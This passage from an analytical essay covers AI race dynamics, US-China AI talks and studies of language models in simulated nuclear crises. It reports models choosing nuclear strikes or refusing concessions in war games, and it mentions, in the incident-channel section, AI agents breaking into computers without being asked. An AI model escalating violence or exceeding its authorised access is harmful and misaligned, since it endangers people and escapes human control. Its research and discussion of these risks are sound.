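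A race makes this worse by leaving less time for safety research and making it harder for rivals to share what they learn. It may also favour whoever takes the least care. Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, feared that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a lead over China and then use the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse the American safety rules, and that the American government would want to use its lead this way. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because a government that had raced for years out of fear of China would find it hard to stop just as victory seemed close.

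Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three dangers to AI takeover and preventive war. Someone could misuse AI that works as intended, rapid change could make one part of society after another fail, and people could gradually hand over power to machines until they could not take it back. The two authors argue that a reader who rejects one of these dangers has little reason to reject the others. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

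The risk of losing control also changes the incentives to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs in the first column below to illustrate the usual case for racing. The second column adds a 15% chance that any race ends in a loss of control, which is worth −10 to each country.

| | No risk of losing control | 15% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 1.9 |
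| Both race | 2 | 0.2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the second column, it prefers not to race if its rival also holds back. It will still race if it expects its rival to, because staying out would expose it to the same danger with no chance of winning. With these numbers, it will hold back only if it sees at least a 61% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman similarly argued that the race was a problem of trust that had been mistaken for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

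### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. Two countries each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of being first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The most important number is C, the harm a catastrophe would do to each country relative to the benefit of winning safely.

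Suppose that the two countries are level, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and there is little technological uncertainty. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause only if it expected its rival to pause, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to do so. If C is above about 8.9, each would pause whatever its rival did.

A clear lead changes this. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries made the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, but the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader holds back for fear of a catastrophe, and the follower uses the chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is roughly what American opponents of a pause expect from China. Above 3.6, both countries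 pause without having to trust each other, whereas countries that are level do so only above 8.9.

A catastrophe that could include human extinction seems well above any of these numbers, so under the model both countries should perhaps have paused already. A likely reason they have not is that their leaders do not believe the 15% figure, or do not believe that superintelligence is near. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, when governments held safety summits and founded safety institutes. Since then the American government has made winning the race an official aim.

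In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win, only more slowly and with no risk, whereas a real moratorium would stop progress for an unknown time and require each side to check that the other was complying. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so opponents of racing have interests of their own. Still, the model shows that a country could want a moratorium for selfish reasons if its leaders take the danger seriously enough, contrary to the usual objection that no country could.

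### Is China racing?

The case for American racing depends heavily on whether China is racing too. Some Chinese companies clearly want to build superintelligence. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a road map towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu mainly meant competition between companies, which would make his skills obsolete whether or not he took part, but he also wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

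The evidence about the Chinese government is weaker. China wants to lead the world in AI, but it could pursue that aim through factories, exports and ordinary military uses. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they find less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American technology companies have used the story to argue against regulation. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed the sale of some powerful chips to China.

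Chinese companies have also given away many of their best models, which would be strange if those models gave them a decisive strategic advantage. Giving models away makes more sense for a company that is behind and wants to take customers from the leader. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. Americans might take this as proof that a secret race had begun. But a company may also keep a model closed to make money or to prevent misuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

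Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes a large American and allied lead in computing power, but says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge what China can do. The comparison with the missile gap is only partly right, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, whereas Americans in 1960 had hardly any evidence about the Soviet missiles they were counting. Outsiders know much less about China's unreleased models and about what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe in an intelligence explosion.

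On present evidence, Chinese companies are racing for customers and better models, but there is little sign that the Chinese state is racing for a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fourth assumption, that a rival is racing or soon will be, is therefore doubtful for now. American policy could make it true, because if Chinese leaders heard American officials talk of dominance and lost access to the chips they needed to keep up, they would have good reason to start the kind of programme that Americans already fear.

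## How people and AI models act in simulated crises

No historical case shows how leaders would act if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers have therefore run simulated crises, in which they can make one side more vulnerable and keep everything else the same. In recent years they have also tested how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such decisions.

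### When a team might lose its nuclear weapons

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether fear of losing nuclear weapons leads people to use them first. Their crisis game had 580 players in 115 teams. More than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience, and 71% were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed border region. In a second, worse crisis, the neighbour invaded, and the players learned that it was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

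The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably hack their nuclear command system and stop them from launching. Others learned that they could do this to the neighbour, that both sides could do it, or that neither could.

| What the briefing said | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
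| Neither side can hack the other | 28% | 0% |
| Only the neighbour can | 28% | 0% |
| Both can | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team can | 41% | 21% |

About 9% of all teams, or roughly nine, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that every team that used nuclear weapons would have it is less than one in 500. None of the teams with a vulnerable command system and no cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, although they should have done so most often if fear of losing those weapons led to early use.

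On the teams that were only vulnerable, about 60% of players said after the first crisis that the weakness had made them more careful, and 48% said so after the second. One player doubted that "our nuclear deterrence was real". But some vulnerable teams protected themselves by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate even if the enemy had only hacked the command system. These teams did not strike first out of fear, but some of their precautions made an accidental war more likely.

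In the second crisis, 82% of teams used the cyber weapon when only they had it, and 92% used it when both sides did. Nineteen teams planned to combine it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They had described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same cautious words, yet players trusted the weapon more than they feared the vulnerability. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

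Overconfidence is probably only part of the explanation. The players' most common reason for using the weapon was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack, so they were afraid too. Frightened teams tended to be cautious when they had no way to disarm the enemy and aggressive when they thought they had one. Jervis would have expected this, because the cyber weapon made striking first look better than waiting.

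The game exaggerated that advantage. The researchers deliberately described a nearly perfect weapon, which they thought unlikely to exist unless a state had built a highly centralised command system. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody retaliated.

There is much less evidence about how people act when a rival is close to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. This result supports the paper's warning about preventive attack. But people who play such a game have to accept that superintelligence is possible and important, which many real leaders may doubt.

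### The first tests of language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of one model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models from 2023, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario was neutral, with no attack before the game began.

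Military strength rose in every scenario with every model, even though the countries could disarm. The researchers called this an arms-race dynamic, but rising strength alone does not show that the countries were reacting to one another. The models may have tended to choose military spending whatever the other countries did, much as the budgets in Richardson's data could have risen for domestic reasons.

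Nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral scenario they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, while the newer GPT-4 never chose one. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them about 7% of the time. GPT-3.5 once launched a preventive attack on a country that had acquired nuclear weapons. The reasons it gave, that country's "nuclear threat" and its own side's dominance in the region, mixed fear with ambition.

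Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The American side had a new AI weapon, which misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. The teams' choices depended on whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo, but what they heard about the weapon's accuracy made no clear difference.

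The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and only 9 for GPT-4o, the newest of the three. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. Disagreement can matter a great deal in a crisis. In the game Schneider and colleagues ran, one player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

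### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The two imaginary states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models announced, truthfully or not, what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

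In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate actual use, because two of the higher levels are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose something less extreme that a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, including threats.

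None of the models made a concession in more than 300 turns, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to yield, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

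The models may have refused to yield simply because that was a good strategy under the game's rules. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained ground in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A model that made a concession would usually have lost ground faster, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. The rules also make it hard to learn much from the restrained models' losses.

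Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive but barely changed the average aggressiveness of the other two models. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model and reached the level of a nuclear strike in only one game of six. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and reached that level in all eight. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split in nuclear strikes this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. In one game, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would win an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

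This looks like strong evidence that fear of losing drives escalation, at least in one model, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the players were told that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence, and the text included the phrase "all options must be considered". Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also reached the nuclear level over minerals and over a disputed territory, so a loss that it could not reverse seems to have been enough, even without a threat to its survival.

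The choice of players mattered as much as the scenario. In a game about whether allies would stay loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. The two cautious players did not escalate out of fear of each other, even though both had been told they would lose allies if they backed down.

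### Losing, level and winning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested fear of losing more directly. He asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a ten-round contest for resources. Only that country had nuclear weapons. The text varied only in whether the country was losing badly, level with its rival or winning comfortably. The table gives the share of 30 runs in English in which each model launched a nuclear strike.

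| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus rarely launched unless it was losing. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro also launched much more often when behind than when ahead. Losing made little or no difference for most of the other models, mainly because they launched nearly every time.

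The design strongly favoured launching. The models read that their leaders expected them to win, that a launch would win at once and that the enemy could not retaliate. The text did not mention civilians. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. A high launch rate may therefore mean only that a model was following the game's rules. The difference in launch rates between losing and winning is more informative, because the rules were the same in both cases.

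### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between courses of action in 151 short scenarios. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the scenarios about escalation, each model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

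Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22%. To test the effect of fear, the researchers added one sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences were always added together, the increase could be due to fear or to the suggestion of a nuclear strike.

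Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may be prejudice, or it may reflect real differences in how the two countries plan to use their weapons. The study has no answers from human experts for comparison.

### How much the results depend on the test

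All three 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2. It launched in all of Touchent's English runs, reached the level of a nuclear strike in 64% of Payne's games, and chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark. Because the model was the same, these differences must come mostly from the experiments' rules, options and wording. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

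Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches a strike. When Claude Sonnet was winning, an instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In Japanese the model often brought up the moral cost of a strike, which the prompt had not mentioned. But reasoning in Japanese lowered the launch rate for only some models, and those that nearly always launched in English did so in Japanese too.

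AI models often answer the same prompt differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

It is unclear whether newer models are safer. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in the tests by Rivera and colleagues, but no study since has put old and new models through the same crisis. Within the Claude Sonnet series, version 4 reached the level of a nuclear strike in most of Payne's games, version 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, and version 4.6 nearly always launched when losing in Touchent's test. These results come from different tests and do not form a trend. None of the three studies tested Anthropic's later Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

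### What simulated crises can show

People who play a war game don't face the consequences of a real war, which could make them bolder than real ministers. Their restraint is therefore better evidence of how people would act in a real crisis than their aggression is, although professionals who play in front of colleagues may also want to look responsible. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, more than 90% of the teams avoided using nuclear weapons in a crisis designed to bring them close to it. This is fairly good evidence that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is strong, at least among people like the players.

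Like human players, models have nothing to lose in a simulated crisis, but they may also lack the dread that people feel. Payne thinks this could explain why his models used small nuclear weapons so readily. He also suggests that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, because no great-power crisis since 1945 has tested it enough. Lamparth and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern before chatbots, in early American war games. When computer models replaced some of the players, play became more "rational" but also included more nuclear use.

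Models may also be reproducing patterns in their training text. Rivera and colleagues suspected that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that the models had picked up this bias, but they did not test the idea. Payne was impressed that his models reasoned about credibility, windows of opportunity and declining power without being told to. He answers the objection that Cold War details had primed them by noting that three models given the same briefing each behaved differently. This shows that the briefing did not determine everything they did, but it could still have made all three more warlike.

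Some of the models' reasoning that fits theories of war probably came from their prompts. Payne treats the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" as evidence that rising and declining powers feel pressure to act early, and he found such reasoning in every game about a shift in power. But in two of the passages he quotes, Claude attributes those words to its instructions. Reasoning repeated from a prompt is weak evidence about whether declining states start wars. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests models on ideas from the study of war, is more careful and does not claim that the models behave like leaders or states.

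The models' behavior matters even if it is a poor guide to how people behave, because armed forces have started to use such systems. The US Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning in 2023, well before Hegseth's project on AI agents for battle planning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence that decision by drafting the options or predicting what an enemy is about to do.

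An officer who used a model this way would probably give it specific instructions, documents and tools, which none of these experiments reproduced. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system as its users have set it up, and asking every question several times. For 42% of the escalation prompts, DeepSeek gave a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, an inconsistency that an officer who asked only once would not see.

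## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed in general terms that people should stay in control of AI, and they promised regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They agreed to no limits on what either country builds. Three days before Trump and Xi last met to discuss AI, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

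### What the two governments agreed

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no results. On 16 November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an easy promise to make, since neither government had said it wanted machines to make that decision. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) sees a resemblance between the agreement's wording and China's later statements about AI.

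Official talks on AI then stopped until Trump's second year back in office. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

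In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each side could tell the other about AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although the Chinese statement gave few details, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

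Each government published its own text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. But the Chinese text still used "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the two texts side by side.

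Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in full in AsiaOne (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention military decisions in its account. It reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

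| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions (November) | People must always be involved | Not mentioned |
| AI in general (November) | American companies must keep their lead | AI must always remain under human control |

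Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or he may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent took to cover weapons. The Chinese wording is broad enough to fit either possibility. But a Chinese officer who read only his own government's account would find no new rule about military AI.

Bessent's versions also differ. One requires people to be involved in "any" military decision, which would cover a drone choosing a target. The other covers only the launch of a "major military operation", so commanders could approve the operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to software. Even the stricter version gives little detail on how closely a person must review each decision. At the reported pace of the American strikes on Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one officer checking every target would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers working around the clock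 would have had about 14 minutes. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### The missing November session

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October about its date and whether senior officials would attend, the spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later the session was still due, and nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

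Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session. The two governments had promised only an "exchange", so they could say that the presidents' conversation was enough, though it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which the presidents are unlikely to have done themselves. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

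The two governments also want different things from the talks. Bessent wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesman welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss worldwide rules (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Such rules could give China more influence over American AI than a hotline would, which may be why the American government has shown more interest in the hotline.

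### What confidence-building measures have done

Lonergan, who earlier argued, with a co-author, that cyber operations rarely escalate, thinks people should judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that an accident or a misreading does not turn into a war. They include no enforcement or verification, and they would not slow AI development in either country or change which is ahead. They can help two states that fear each other, but they will not stop a greedy state that has already decided to attack.

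The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. The hotline, a pair of teleprinter links, cut this to minutes. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were only going to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*. Without that message, the Soviets might well have thought that the United States was joining the war.

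Washington and Moscow have kept their hotline ever since and have modernised it several times. But it could not ensure that either side told the truth. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and publicly called Brezhnev's reply false. It also did not prevent the war scare of 1983, because a hotline helps only if somebody knows there is something to explain.

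In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967, Soviet ships scraped an American destroyer two days in a row. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep their distance, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Officers met every year to go over complaints. In 1985 John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement.

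The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, although it did not end every confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement probably lasted because both navies risked losing ships and sailors, and because captains could see whether the other side was obeying the rules. Neither condition holds very well for AI. American officials can't see, for example, whether a Chinese general is checking the targets his software suggests.

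Such measures have worked less well between the United States and China. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air that resembled those of 1972, but in 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Chinese officials object to American military flights near their coast, so they have little wish to make those flights safer. They have also treated talks as a favour they can withdraw. If China closed an AI channel whenever relations were bad, the channel would be unavailable when it was needed.

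### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They did not rule out spying for national security, and they said nothing clear about prepositioning. The Chinese intrusions into American water and power companies therefore did not break this promise.

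The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. The agreement may have contributed to the decline, which had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before it was made. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions by the summer of 2015. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and trying to stop officers from hacking for private gain. Some of the remaining hackers had become harder to detect, so FireEye may have missed part of their work.

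The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China was breaking the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of commercial theft. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The agreement probably helped reduce commercial hacking for two or three years, while the threat of sanctions was recent. This is evidence that China will change its behaviour under pressure, but only weak evidence that it will keep a promise without that pressure.

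### What an AI incident channel could do

An AI channel would be most useful after an accident that looked like an attack. American AI agents have already broken into computers without anyone asking them to. If a swarm of such agents got into Chinese power companies during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials would want to explain quickly that their government had not sent it.

Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe an American message that the intrusion was an accident, since a government that was attacking deliberately might send the same message. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If the United States would always send the message after an accident, and would send it as cover in half of all deliberate attacks, the message lowers that chance to about 11%. An attacker would hardly ever include the addresses the agents are using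 and a way to shut them down. If the message included these details, and an attacker would reveal them in 5% of deliberate attacks, the chance would fall to about 1%.

The channel will therefore be much more useful if the two sides agree in advance what an alert should contain. Berkowitz points out that it's not yet clear which incidents would call for one. Each government also has reasons to stay silent. An alert could embarrass the company responsible, show the rival what an unreleased model can do, or reveal that the sender has lost control of it. China's worries about AI also include the security of the Communist Party, as Lonergan notes, so its officials might consider a flood of AI-written political messages a serious incident when American officials would not.

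### Why binding limits are harder

A government that accepts a limit on its own AI needs to know that its rival is doing the same. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem for medium-range missiles by banning them completely. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles and railway cars that were large enough to carry a banned missile. They did not need to see the factory's other work, and a single banned missile would have proved Soviet cheating. Inspectors of AI would have no such simple object to look for. Models are as hard to count as cyber weapons, and how capable a model is may depend on tools and instructions that its users can change within hours.

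Most proposals therefore start with chips. Advanced AI chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large training run needs a great many. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If training runs were limited to 10²⁷ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, a run at the limit would need about 290,000 H200s for 100 days. With cooling, they would use roughly 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites could probably find a site that large from its cooling equipment and power lines.

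Observers could not see what the chips were being used for. The same building could be used to train a new model, run an old one for millions of customers or forecast the weather. A government could also split the work among 20 sites of 20 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary commercial data centres, although training across distant sites is more difficult. A fixed limit also soon goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, a ninth as many chips, about 32,000, would be enough after two years.

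Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more by comparing the chips with the manufacturer's serial numbers, measuring the power they used and seeing how they were connected. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would later have to show the inspectors a training history that matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a government used 1% of its declared chips for secret training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A sample of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared building, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, including those made in China.

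Inspection of this kind would expose secrets. A training history could reveal the methods that give a company its lead. The model itself is even more valuable, because an inspector who copied it would have stolen years of work. Some technical schemes would have a machine check the records and report only whether they passed, but both governments would have to trust the machine, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. A rival considering sabotage could also use a list of data centres to choose targets, just as the United States could have used inspections to target Khrushchev's four launchers.

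The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to help a rival win a war, while weaker ones would miss the cheating. A level of inspection between the two can work, as it did for missiles. For AI, that middle range looks very narrow at present because the armed forces, the companies and their customers share the same chips. Better technical checks could widen it, and the American and Chinese governments could work on these without first agreeing on a limit.

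### Would China cheat?

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that usually favours strong nuclear forces, published the objection that China would cheat on such agreements and seeks them because it is behind.

The record of 2015 gives the charge of cheating some support. But the charge matters much more for a limit on training than for a dialogue and a hotline, which contain few promises to break. Even a limit can work if inspectors would notice cheating before the cheater benefited. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries stop. If China secretly resumed work at its old speed and inspectors took three months to notice, it would have closed half the gap. If the American lead was only three months, China would have caught up. The objection is therefore strong when the lead is short and inspection is slow, which is roughly the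 present situation.

The claim about China's motives is less convincing. American officials proposed the incident channel, and Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had made with 28 countries in July. Sceptics on each side can read the other's willingness to talk as weakness, so that willingness is poor evidence of who is behind. A country that is behind would also have a reason to refuse a limit that froze both sides where they were.

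Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials answer the objection differently, saying that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. This seems right, particularly because so little is known about China's unreleased models or what its leaders believe. A Chinese expert's questions about testing, for instance, could show which dangers his government takes seriously. But the Chinese learn from American questions too, and they will say less if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses. The benefit to the United States depends on choosing subjects where both sides gain from being open, such as how to stop a runaway AI agent, and avoiding those where an answer would help an attacker.

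### Tighter chip controls during the talks

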